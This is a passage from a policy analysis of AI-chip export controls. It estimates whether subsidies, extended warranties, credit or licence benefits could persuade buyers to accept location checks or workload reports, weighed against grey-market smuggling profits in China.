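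The subsidy comes on top of these low bids. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government pays the whole cost for companies building foundation models (large general-purpose models) and 40 per cent for other users. For a B200 in use 70 per cent of the time, the 40 per cent subsidy is worth about $7,900 a year and the full subsidy about $19,800.

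Users may value the hours at less than that. A consultant told Singh (2026, *India's AI compute race*) that leases end after seven days, which is risky for anyone partway through adapting a model. A research manager complained about past failures at AIRAWAT, a public supercomputer, and thought reliability mattered as much as buying hardware.

Applicants have to identify themselves and say how many hours they need, and officials look more closely at large requests. The subsidy therefore partly pays for disclosure, even though the chips need no location check. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that subsidised access to monitored clouds can keep more activity visible to auditors, but would not retain users who are trying to avoid oversight. Gomes infers this from how people have evaded export controls. Nobody appears to have tested it by varying the price of monitored compute.

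A government could instead attach free hours to the purchase of governed chips. IndiaAI's official price list, the *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026), lists a March price of 1,224 rupees an hour for a server with eight H100s, or $1.70 per chip-hour. A thousand free H100 hours with each governed chip would be worth about $1,700 to a buyer who needed them and could rent at that price, but nothing to a buyer with idle chips of its own.

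India may have more AI chips than its users need. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) quotes an official saying there was "not enough uptake". The government has therefore promised to buy five years of GPU time from the winners of the latest bidding round. If the promise covered every hour of a B200 at April's price, the payments would be worth about $107,000 per chip today. An operator that could otherwise sell only half its hours at that price would gain about $54,000 per chip. An operator that could rent the chip abroad for $6 an hour would match the guaranteed income by selling 54 per cent of its hours, so it might not want the guarantee.

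Guaranteed demand could therefore be a larger inducement than any discount on the chip, but it is also very expensive. The mission's compute budget is about 45.6 billion rupees, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026), and suppliers had brought in more than 45,000 GPUs by June. That is roughly $11,300 per GPU, well short of $107,000. Actual spending may be far lower. According to veda.ng (2026), a personal website that tracks the mission's finances, the whole programme had received less than 4 per cent of its approved money by early February.

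### Warranty and repair

Nvidia's normal warranty lasts three years, and the company usually replaces chips that fail in that time. It cannot legally do so for smuggled chips in China, so firms in Shenzhen now repair them. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, described about a dozen of these firms. One repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, mostly H100s and A100s, for $1,400 to $2,800 each. Another repaired up to 200 a month and charged about 10 per cent of the original price.

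Industry sources told Reuters that a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. This rule of thumb comes from people who earn money from repairs, in a market where many chips have run continuously for years, but it allows a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose that no chips fail in the first two years and that a third of the chips fail in each of the next three years. Each repair costs 10 per cent of the original price, or $6,900 for a B300, and the owner also loses a month's rent. One failed chip in ten is beyond repair, and its owner loses the chip's current value instead of paying the repair fee. As in the earlier examples, the price and the rent fall evenly to zero over six years.

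| Year of use | Chip's price at start of year | Expected loss without a warranty | Loss as share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $69,000 | $0 | 0% |
| 2 | $57,500 | $0 | 0% |
| 3 | $46,000 | $4,400 | 10% |
| 4 | $34,500 | $3,800 | 11% |
| 5 | $23,000 | $3,200 | 14% |

The loss appears suddenly in the third year, then shrinks in dollars but grows as a share of the chip's value. The true losses in the first two years are above zero because some chips have defects and fail early.

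A three-year warranty would cover only the third year's loss, which is worth about $3,300 today, or $2,400 if the repair fee is the lower $2,800. Nvidia could extend the warranty to five years as a reward for accepting governed chips. A legitimate buyer can already pay for authorised repairs, so the extension would save it the repair bills and the value of the dead chips but no rent. That would be worth about $4,000 to the buyer. It would cost Nvidia less than that if a replacement chip costs much less to make than to buy.

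Independent workshops replace most of what a warranty provides. Without them, every failed chip would be a total loss, and the third year would cost $15,300 per chip before lost rent, instead of $3,600. Shilov reports in *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs* that technicians can replace fans and small components and resolder processors. They cannot fix a cracked chip or one whose base layer has come apart, but such failures are relatively rare. Gamers Nexus found workshops that rebuilt banned cards with more memory than Nvidia's own versions.

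High grey-market prices help sustain the repair trade. According to TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*, an H100 sold for $45,000 to $53,000 on Chinese black-market sites in July 2025, so even a $2,800 repair cost about 6 per cent as much as a replacement.

Nvidia told Reuters that using restricted products without approved hardware, software and support was a "nonstarter, both technically and economically". The workshops handle enough chips to suggest otherwise, at least for the H100 and A100. Newer machines may be harder to repair, and the workshops' record with Blackwell chips is too short to judge.

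### Drivers and firmware

Chips also need drivers, the programs a computer uses to control them, and firmware, the software stored on the chip or its board. A smuggler's customer can copy a driver from a licensed machine for free. Firmware is harder to replace because Nvidia's recent chips run only firmware that Nvidia has digitally signed. A workshop can therefore install an old version but cannot write a new one.

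The harm from missing updates grows as a chip ages, because new AI software starts to need features that old drivers and firmware lack. If the chip kept up in its first year and then fell behind by another 2 per cent of output each year, the owner would lose about $2,400 over four years. Losing the warranty as well would bring the total to about $5,700, a little below the tenth of the chip's price used earlier to correct the grey-market premium. An owner who could copy every update would lose only the warranty.

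Vendor support counts as an inducement only if the manufacturer would withhold it from buyers who refuse monitoring. But taking it away could anger customers who have done nothing wrong.

### How the sums compare with the price of a chip

| Inducement for one B300 | Worth today | Share of chip's price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent off the price | $6,900 | 10% |
| Two more years of warranty | $4,000 | 6% |
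| Loan guarantee that saves three points of interest | $3,650 | 5% |
| Half-price electricity for four years | $3,100 | 5% |
| 1,000 free H100 hours | $1,700 | 2% |

All five add up to about $19,400, or 28 per cent of the price. That would cover the highest estimated cost of workload reports, $15,900, but not the $22,000 that the hypothetical laboratory with a hidden project needed.

Almost any item in the table would matter to a university buying 100 chips, because its fixed costs per chip are high and it may have no other source of money. A small cloud firm in Southeast Asia would probably care most about credit, because it borrows at higher rates than Microsoft or Amazon. An extra $5,000 on each of 100,000 chips would certainly matter to Microsoft or Amazon, but they already have good reasons to buy governed chips without it.

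All five inducements together equal about 6 per cent of the November grey-market premium on a B300, so they would matter little to a Chinese company that depends on smugglers. It would care far more about permission to buy the chip. Resellers would compare the package with their profit. The Taiwanese group accused of shipping B300s to China allegedly made about $35,500 per chip, nearly twice the value of the package.

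### Paying buyers who would have accepted anyway

In the invented market of 100 buyers, most of a cash payment went to those who needed no reward. To calculate the waste in general, let *a* be the share of paid chips that would have been governed anyway, and *I* the payment per chip. Then

cost per additional governed chip = *I* / (1 − *a*)

If a government pays $5,000 on each of 100,000 chips, it spends $500 million. If 90,000 of them would have been governed anyway, it gets 10,000 additional governed chips at $50,000 each, almost three quarters of the price of a B300. The cost per additional governed chip would be $10,000 if half would have been governed anyway, and $500,000 if 99 per cent would have been.

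For location checks, *a* is probably high, because many owners joined Fleet Intelligence without a reward. It could be much lower for workload reports.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) raise the same problem with an existing scheme in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warning Washington against approving "deals industry would pursue anyway". Companies had submitted 78 applications to that programme by July, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), and officials would have to ask whether each sale depended on their help.

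Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, applies the test to India. He argues that competition makes computing cheaper without public money, so a subsidy mostly makes it cheaper a few years sooner. His premise fits 2026 badly, since rents for every GPU model were higher than normal ageing would predict. Even if a subsidy brings in users who could not otherwise afford the chips, the government still has to know whether they would have used unmonitored compute without it.

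A subsidy still benefits a willing buyer that did not need it. The Indian government may be content with that if the buyer is an Indian start-up, but the US government would have less reason to be content if the money went to a foreign cloud company. At the average cost given earlier, the same $500 million would pay for about 2,000 more export-control staff for a year.

A government can reduce the waste by paying only groups with a low *a*. Suppose firms that would have governed 98 per cent of their chips anyway buy 80,000 of the 100,000 chips, and firms that would have governed 58 per cent buy the other 20,000. If the government pays $5,000 per chip only to the second group, and all of them accept, it spends $100 million on 8,400 additional governed chips, or about $11,900 each. India already pays different rates by type of use, which is easy to check, but reluctance to accept monitoring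 is much harder to check, and firms in the first group would have good reason to claim it.

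## How buyers' responses change the market

The estimates so far assume that nothing else changes when a government makes its offer. In practice, some buyers will accept and others will refuse, and regulators will probably treat the two groups differently. A few of those who accept will intend to divert the chips anyway. The offer also changes how many ungoverned chips are left to smuggle, and therefore what smugglers can charge.

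### What a refusal reveals

Buyers with the least to hide need the smallest inducement, so they accept monitoring first. The remaining buyers are more likely to be hiding something, which gives a regulator a reason to be suspicious of refusal. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981 about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Economists call the result unravelling, because silence looks worse each time another seller offers proof, until only the worst sellers stay silent.

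For AI chips, the argument needs these premises:

- Each buyer knows how many of its chips are missing from their approved site.
- A buyer that accepts monitoring reveals the true number and cannot fake a better one.
- Accepting costs the buyer nothing.
- The regulator knows that every buyer was free to accept.
- The more missing chips the regulator expects, the worse it treats the buyer.

Suppose the share of missing chips at Malaysian cloud firms ranges evenly from zero to 40 per cent. For each percentage point it expects to be missing, the regulator raises the chance of refusing the firm's next licence by one point, which costs the firm about $265 per chip on the earlier figures. If no firm accepts monitoring, the regulator expects 20 per cent to be missing everywhere, and each firm loses $5,300 per chip. Every firm with less than 20 per cent missing would then do better by accepting.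 Once those firms have accepted, the average among the rest is 30 per cent, so firms with 20 to 30 per cent missing accept too. The average rises to 35 per cent, then 37.5, until every firm with less than 40 per cent missing has accepted without the regulator paying any inducement.

If accepting has a cost, *c*, unravelling stops before every firm accepts. In this example, the share of firms that refuse is *c* / 5,300. About 9 per cent refuse if accepting costs $500 per chip, and 26 per cent if it costs $1,380, the highest estimate for a location check. Above $5,300 no firm volunteers, so refusal gives no information about a firm. Workload reports could cost up to $15,900, so unravelling is much more likely to work for location checks than for workload reports.

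The example also gives every firm the same *c*. A company that processes medical records may have all its chips and still refuse monitoring because its customers insist on secrecy. If nine firms in 100 refuse because they have chips missing and ten refuse because of their customers, a regulator that treats every refuser as a smuggler is wrong about ten of the 19. In the car-insurance study, only 10 to 20 per cent of drivers completed the monitoring, so most of those who stayed out must have been ordinary drivers.

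Refusal also reveals little about a company if its government made the decision. If Beijing forbids ByteDance to accept American location checks, the regulator learns nothing about ByteDance's chips. The US can penalise the company anyway. Kurland (2024), an export-enforcement official, told a Senate committee that buyers whose legitimacy inspectors cannot confirm may go on an "Unverified List", which restricts their use of licence exceptions. According to Axelrod (2023), then head of export enforcement at BIS, a company can end up on that list if its government has not allowed an inspection within 60 days. Under an October 2022 rule, the government's delay can also be a basis for putting the company on the Entity List, the main US trade blacklist. The policy makes sense as pressure on foreign governments, which may not want their companies to lose American supplies, but it is a poor way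 to identify companies that divert chips.

If a check is too easy to pass, the regulator learns little about the firms that accept it. A cloud firm with undisclosed Chinese tenants can accept a location check without risk, because its chips never leave the building. A firm could also enrol only the chips it can account for, so the regulator has to compare the number enrolled with the number the firm bought.

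Installing a monitoring tool is also a weaker signal when it is required. The owners who enrolled more than 100,000 GPUs in Fleet Intelligence before December 2026 mostly did so voluntarily. Now that Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to use the tool, a firm that installs it shows only that it wants to keep buying from Nvidia.

### Buyers who accept in order to divert

A government often has to grant a benefit in exchange for a promise, and a reseller can make the same promise as an honest buyer and may want the benefit more. Approved status is worth up to $26,500 per chip to a cloud firm that cannot get B300s without it. To someone planning to sell the chips in China, it was worth up to $306,000 per chip in late November 2026, before costs. Offering access as an inducement therefore attracts resellers, whom it should exclude, more strongly than honest buyers.

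Two American investigations each involved a company that obtained restricted hardware by appearing to be an acceptable customer. Neither concerned governed chips, but they show how large the problem could be.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, and two associates with conspiring to divert the company's servers to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and claimed to be their end user. The department gives a figure for the diversion itself only from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. If each cost about $300,000, roughly the American price of a B200 server at the time, that would be 1,700 servers, or 13,600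 chips. Prosecutors also allege that the group tried to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors.

One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Sun's plea does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China or whether Liaw, who has pleaded not guilty, took part. The third man was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Supermicro is not a defendant.

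Much less is proved about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm. Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation in 2023, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today, *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents visited the firm with Singaporean officers. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation (MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*).

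BIS did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List until November 2026. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had taken place. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule, found no reports of criminal charges against the firm. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). An unnamed Indonesian official told reporters that police had searched Megaspeed's Indonesian arm at the FBI's request and found server racks but no GPUs, and that investigators believed much of the hardware had gone to China (The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026)).

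It is unclear what Nvidia checked in those four days, but it cannot have been much. A faster licence is one of the most valuable inducements a government can offer, but it carries the same risk if the government saves time by vetting less. Monitoring after delivery can partly make up for weaker vetting, provided the chips keep reporting.

A few large resellers can take a big share of a scheme's benefits. Suppose that 95 honest firms each order 500 chips through a fast lane, and five resellers each order 5,000. The resellers are 5 per cent of the applicants but would receive about a third of the chips. If the government also paid $5,000 per chip, the resellers would collect $125 million. Vetting that stopped four of the five would cut the resellers' share of the chips to about 10 per cent. It therefore makes sense to vet the largest orders most closely, especially when they come from new companies.

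Vetting stops some orders. Gerut describes an American case in which three people allegedly tried to buy 750 servers, most of them with restricted chips, for $170 million by pretending that the buyers were in Thailand. A supplier's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed.

The form of the benefit also affects who gains from it. Four years of cheap electricity is worth about $3,100 per chip to an honest operator, and two more years of warranty about $4,000, but neither is worth anything to a reseller whose chips have left the country. A cash discount is worth as much to that reseller as to anyone else. Paying the discount in yearly instalments, for as long as the chips report from the approved site, would prevent the reseller from collecting most of it.

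### What happens to the grey-market price

Smugglers draw on the same supply as lawful buyers in third countries. If an inducement persuades those buyers to order governed chips, fewer ungoverned ones remain for smugglers to divert, and the price in China rises. How much it rises depends on how readily Chinese buyers stop buying as chips get more expensive, which nobody appears to have measured. The table shows what would happen if the supply of smuggled chips fell by 20 per cent.

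| Fall in purchases when the price rises 1 per cent | Change in price | Change in smugglers' total sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | +56% | +25% |
| 1 per cent | +25% | 0 |
| 2 per cent | +12% | −11% |

In every row, a smuggler who can still get chips earns more on each one. In the first row, smugglers as a group take in more money than before, although they deliver a fifth fewer chips. That money could attract new smugglers and restore part of the lost supply.

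The buyers who can pay least, such as start-ups and universities, drop out. Some of them turn to worse hardware. In June 2026, after an earlier crackdown, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese buyers were adapting gaming processors for AI work and bidding up the price of old A100s. Others buy Chinese chips, and Freedom Bunker says that China's technology giants are moving much of their 2027 chip budgets to domestic suppliers. A well-funded laboratory with a secret project could keep buying smuggled chips, in which case the number of smuggled chips would fall proportionally more than the harm they do.

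The price increase lowers the reservation inducement *R* of someone who uses smuggled chips, because he has to pay more for them. A reseller gains more from each sale, which raises his *h* and therefore his *R*. In late 2025 the premium on a B300 was about $9,000, and the $19,400 package of subsidies and support would have exceeded everything a reseller could earn from the chip. By November 2026 the premium was about 16 times the package.

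### The weeks after the November rule

The rule on remote access shows how quickly the two markets can separate. Stan reports that sellers began offering deals for thousands of B300s soon after it took effect on 19 November. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI hardware, said the surge was a direct result of the rule and that one seller had given it as the reason for selling. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies. Freedom Bunker cites a report that multi-year rents for some advanced chips fell by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks, mainly in Southeast Asia. It also says an expert consulted by JPMorgan saw no sign that new chips were pushing down the price of older ones.

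Most of the rise in B300 prices inside China came before the rule, and deliveries there now took several weeks or longer. The clearest immediate effect of the rule was therefore a fall in prices outside China. Inside China, it probably helped keep an already very high price from falling.

The rule drove Chinese tenants out of foreign data centres, which left chips idle there and probably increased demand for chips in China. Nvidia also asked its manufacturing partners to stop server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. An inducement would have a different effect because it would influence only lawful buyers' choices, and would do so slowly, as they ordered new machines.

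The idle chips could still end up in China. A Goldman Sachs analyst estimated that China-linked AI work used 0.5 to 0.75 gigawatts in Southeast Asia, or 15 to 25 per cent of the power demand of data centres operating there (Freedom Bunker). At 2 kilowatts each, that would be 250,000 to 375,000 B300s, though the real mix includes other chips. If smugglers obtained one in ten, they would have 25,000 to 37,500 chips, roughly a tenth of what Epoch AI thinks they smuggled in 2025. The Chinese price might then fall for a time, though one trader instead expected supplies to run out within two or three months (Hindustan Times).

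A government might get more from an inducement for these second-hand chips than from one for new chips, because Nvidia's requirement may not cover machines that neoclouds already own and need to sell. Cheap credit for lawful buyers who enrol the chips in a location check would help move them into governed use before a smuggler made an offer.

### A dollar of inducement and a dollar of detection

In the decision formula, a dollar added to the inducement, *I*, affects a buyer as much as a dollar added to the expected penalty, *e*. The two differ greatly in cost to the government, which pays *I* on every chip whose buyer accepts, while *e* falls only on people who break the law.

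Suppose a government has $100 million to spend on a market of 100,000 chips a year. Spent on inducements, that is $1,000 per chip. To add $1,000 to *e* instead, the government has to raise the chance of catching a diverted chip by an amount that depends on the offender's loss. Gerut reports that BIS fined Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, $252 million for illegal shipments worth $126 million. A fine of twice the price of a B300 would be about $137,500, so the chance of being caught would have to rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

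The Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 export-control positions for 2027, or about $418,000 per position including all the bureau's costs. At that rate, $100 million would pay for about 240 people for a year. Gerut says the request would double the workforce, which implies a current staff of about 540, so 240 more people would be an increase of about 44 per cent. If the chance of being caught rose half as fast as the number of staff, detection would be the better use of the money wherever that chance already exceeds about 3.3 per cent. This overstates the case for detection, because the staff also deal with other goods and new investigators need time to learn the work.

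Fines can also cover some of the cost. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the year to May 2026, close to the budget requested for 2027. But $252 million of that came from Applied Materials, and a shell company would have far less money to collect.

Delay also weakens the threat. Most of these investigations take years, and a $137,500 fine due in three years is worth about $103,000 today. The chance of being caught would then have to rise by almost one percentage point for the threat to match the inducement.

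People must also believe that they might be caught. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, Liaw's contacts twice sent him news of other people accused of smuggling AI chips, and he carried on each time (Fortune (2026)). If that is true, his fear of being caught did not outweigh the profit. There have been few prosecutions. By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, while Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 280,000 chips in 2025 alone.

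The rising price of chips in China has made deterrence much harder. Suppose a reseller who is caught loses the money from the sale and pays a fine of twice the American price. In late 2025, when he could make about $9,000 on a B300, a 5 per cent chance of being caught would have eliminated his expected profit. In November 2026, when he could make about $306,000, it would have taken a chance of about 60 per cent. An inducement that reduces the supply of ungoverned chips without adding any lawful supply to China further raises the chance of being caught needed to deter him.

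Inducements can also help inspectors by letting them focus on fewer sites. Suppose 500 sites hold advanced chips and inspectors can visit 50 a year, so each has a 10 per cent chance of a visit. If 400 sites accept governed chips and inspectors concentrate on the other 100, the chance there rises to 50 per cent with no extra staff. If every visit uncovered any missing chips, the expected penalty for a reseller at one of those sites would rise from about $51,000 to about $256,000 per B300. That would still be less than his profit at November prices, but it would deter him far more than any plausible cash inducement could.

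The inspectors cannot ignore the 400 sites that accepted, or accepting would become the safest course for a reseller. If they spent ten of their 50 visits on those sites, the chance of a visit would be 2.5 per cent there and 40 per cent at the rest. Location checks can cover the 400 sites cheaply between visits, but inspectors have to visit when a chip stops reporting, so they need to keep some time free.

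## Running the estimate for each type of buyer

With a range for every term, an analyst can check whether the largest plausible package of inducements exceeds each type of buyer's reservation inducement, *R*. The figures below are in dollars per B300, at an American price of about $69,000. The cost of being monitored comes from the section on legitimate buyers, the premium and the smuggler's costs from the section on grey-market prices, and the value of each benefit from the sections on licences and subsidies.

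The size of the package depends on whether the buyer needs an American licence. A buyer that doesn't need one can receive only subsidies and support. The low estimate for this buyer is $4,000, for two more years of warranty. The middle estimate is $10,750, which adds half-price electricity and a loan guarantee, and the high estimate is $19,400, for all five subsidies. For a buyer that needs a licence, the low estimate is $6,800, for faster approval alone. The middle estimate is $21,550, for a faster and more certain licence plus the middle set of subsidies. The high estimate is $39,000, for the same licence with all five subsidies and a larger quota.

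| Buyer and level of monitoring | *R*: low / middle / high | Largest package: low / middle / high | Basis of *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| American or allied cloud firm, location check | 190 / 500 / 1,380 | 4,000 / 10,750 / 19,400 | Inferred from costs, with guessed staff time |
| The same firm, workload report | 530 / 2,900 / 15,900 | 4,000 / 10,750 / 19,400 | Slowdown measured, harm from leaks guessed |
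| Brazilian university with 100 chips, location check | 700 / 1,800 / 4,500 | 6,800 / 21,550 / 30,200 | Guessed staff time |
| Honest Southeast Asian cloud firm, location check | 190 / 500 / 1,380 | 6,800 / 21,550 / 39,000 | As for the allied firm |
| Southeast Asian reseller to China, location check | 138,000 / 245,000 / 356,000 | 6,800 / 21,550 / 39,000 | Prices measured from quotations, smuggler's costs inferred |
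| Chinese AI company with ordinary aims, workload report, if both governments allowed the sale | −6,500 / −4,100 / 90,900 | 225,000 / 306,000 / 363,000 | Support inferred, exposure of old chips guessed |
| Laboratory outside China with a hidden project, workload report | 15,500 / 62,900 / 322,000 | 6,800 / 21,550 / 39,000 | Guessed |
| Military-linked, Russian and Iranian buyers | No usable evidence | None | None |

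Few of the inputs are measurements. Reporters have collected B300 prices in China and the United States, trackers publish rental rates, and researchers have timed the slowdown from confidential computing. The packages are estimates based on those rents and on assumed interest rates, power use and failure rates. Nobody has data on what a leaked workload report would cost or what a hidden project is worth. The laboratory's middle figure reuses the invented $60,000. Its high figure assumes that the work could otherwise be done only on a smuggled B300.

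### An allied cloud firm

Suppose a Japanese cloud firm wants 5,000 B300s and can buy the same chip from the same dealer with or without a location check. It has nothing to hide, the prices are equal and both purchases are lawful. All the terms except the cost of monitoring are zero, so

*R* = 500 + 0 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 500

The firm needs no American licence, so a faster licence is worth nothing to it. Two more years of warranty would still be worth eight times *R*, or $20 million on the whole order, compared with the $2.5 million that consenting would cost the firm. A manufacturer could therefore offer much less, and many firms would probably consent without any inducement.

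For a workload report, *R* rises to about $2,900 for a firm that mainly runs finished models, and could reach $15,900 for a firm that trains its own models and distrusts whoever reads the reports. Part of that cost now exists even without monitoring. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own them. A licence requirement can also arise later if a data centre starts serving such customers with chips it already has. Katten adds that the rule covers customers who train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries.

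The Japanese firm must therefore ask its tenants awkward questions whether or not the chips report their workloads, and those who object will leave. The earlier estimate included a loss of up to $1,800 per chip from departing tenants. Without that loss, the highest *R* is about $14,100. The full set of subsidies would cover this amount, but the middle package would not.

### A reseller whose profit comes from diversion

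A Malaysian reseller buys B300s at the American price and plans to sell them in China. A working location check would stop him, so *h* is the premium he would lose, about $306,000 at late November prices. Against this he has to set the seizures and prison risk that smuggling involves. Those came to between $8,000 and $61,000 per chip, with a midpoint of about $35,000. He would also have a lawful business if he kept the chip and rented it out, and that would earn him about $26,500. With $500 for the check itself,

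*R* = 500 + 306,000 − 35,000 − 26,500 = 245,000

The largest package is worth $39,000, less than a sixth of what a smuggler would need. A trader quoted by Hindustan Times claimed that people in the business had earned around $15 million a month, which is the profit on six servers at the grey-market premium. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) calculates that smugglers would make $6 billion to $11 billion before costs by moving one in ten of the chips left idle abroad by the November rule. The largest package on the same chips would be worth $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

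The low figure in the table, $138,000, is based on the smallest premium in the November reports and the highest smuggling costs, and it is still more than three times the largest package.

### A Chinese AI company with ordinary aims

A company in Hangzhou wants B300s to run a shopping assistant. It can get them only from smugglers, who charge about $3 million for an eight-chip server. The same server costs between $550,000 and $1.2 million in the United States. Being allowed to buy at the American price would save the company $1.8 million to $2.45 million per server, or about $225,000 to $306,000 per chip. The table's high figure of $363,000 is based on the highest price quoted in Shenzhen and the lowest American price.

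If Washington gave this permission only to companies that accept governed chips, the permission would itself be an inducement. The saving then belongs in *I*, and the price gap has to come out of *R* so that it does not count twice. A location check would be of little use, since Washington would already know that the chips were in China, so the calculation uses the cost of a workload report. The company would also gain about $7,000 of support that smuggled chips lack:

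*R* = 2,900 + 0 − 7,000 = −4,100

Lawful access is worth six to eight times as much to the company as the largest package of other inducements, and the company would accept the reports without being paid. A company that could not afford smuggled chips and would otherwise buy from Huawei would save less, but a governed B300 would probably still be the better purchase.

A company that already has smuggled chips could be deterred from signing up by the risk of losing them. A smuggled B300 would sell for about $375,000. If signing up brought a 20 per cent chance of losing each one, a company with one smuggled chip for every new chip it bought would expect to lose $75,000 per new chip. This loss accounts for most of the $90,900 in the table, and a promise to ignore past purchases would remove it.

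#### The conflict with the controls

When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the United States was committed to "global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping sensitive technology from threatening national security. The shopping assistant serves such a purpose. But the controls also limit the total advanced computing power Chinese companies have, and a governed B300 in Hangzhou adds as much to that total as a smuggled one.

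Lawful sales would probably be much larger than smuggled ones. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. If Nvidia sold them a quarter as many B300s, and each counted as two and a half H100s, China would gain about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, or 45 per cent of the AI computing power ChinaTalk estimates it has now. Workload reports could confirm that the new chips ran shopping assistants while companies moved their older chips to unreported work.

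Officials may also misjudge which buyers have ordinary aims. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian-language summary of *Washington Post* reporting from Shenzhen, reports that in early 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies, two of which had links to the army.

Supporters of lawful sales argue that such sales would take business from smugglers. According to Freedom Bunker, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said that Jensen Huang thought it would be good to allow Blackwell chips into China. President Trump has suggested that this could happen in two to three years, once newer generations are on sale. By then, access to a B300 would be worth far less than $306,000. The offer would also lose value if Nvidia sold enough B300s to satisfy Chinese demand, because the price of smuggled chips would fall towards the lawful price.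 The buyer would then have less reason to keep accepting reports, so Washington would have to limit supply to preserve the inducement.

#### If Beijing refuses

With the middle figures, Beijing would block the sale if it valued having the company buy a Chinese chip instead (*d*) at more than about $310,000. Nobody has measured *d*, but for the H200s stuck in Hong Kong it has evidently been larger than what most companies would have saved.

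If Beijing refuses, the company goes on buying smuggled B300s, so the premium and the reseller's *R* stay high. Washington could instead license the company to rent governed chips abroad, which Beijing has not stopped its companies from doing. The November rule exists largely to prevent such rentals, so BIS would have to give up part of its purpose there too.

### How much buyers of one kind differ

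How many resellers would accept depends on the spread, *s*, of the logit curve as well as on the figure for a typical reseller. Nobody has data on *s* for chips, but studies of tax evasion give a rough value because they measure how many more people evade taxes as the gain from evasion rises.

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong for 1,663 products. Without evasion or errors, the two records would match. Each extra percentage point of Chinese tax widened the gap by about 3 per cent. The effect was smaller, about 1.7 per cent, when they measured how the gap changed between 1997 and 1998 as China cut its tariffs.

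On a logit curve, this converts to a spread of *s* = *w* / *β*, as a fraction of the price of the goods, where *w* is the share of goods by value that escapes the tax and *β* is the effect of tax on the gap, 2.93 or 1.71. *w* is uncertain because China recorded some goods from elsewhere as Hong Kong's own. The median gap for the higher-taxed product groups implies that about 20 per cent was missing, and the average gap for goods with relatively more direct trade implies about 43 per cent. The spread is then between 7 and 25 per cent of the price, or about $4,800 to $17,500 on a B300.

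Cigarettes give similar figures. In *Relative Tax Rates, Proximity and Cigarette Tax Noncompliance*, Wang, Merriman and Chaloupka (2016) examined littered packs from 132 American communities and found that on average 21 per cent lacked the right tax stamp. Their fitted logit curve predicts 15.3 per cent where a smoker could save 15 cents of tax for each mile travelled to a cheaper place, and 59.3 per cent where the saving was 55 cents. These two predictions imply a spread of about 19 cents a mile. For a smoker five miles from the border, that is 96 cents a pack, or 16 per cent of an assumed price of $6. The same percentage of a B300's price is $11,000.

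Merriman (2010), in *The Micro-geography of Tax Avoidance*, found that three quarters of littered packs in Chicago lacked the city's stamp, and that a tax gap of $2.68 cut the chance of a local stamp by almost 60 per cent. If he meant percentage points, the spread is about 95 cents a pack, almost the same. Prieger and Kulick (2018), in *Cigarette Taxes and Illicit Trade in Europe*, estimated that adding €1 of tax per pack raises the illicit share of the market by 5 to 12 percentage points. Assuming an illicit share of 10 per cent and a pack price of €5, the spread is 15 to 36 per cent of the price, or $10,400 to $24,800 on a B300.

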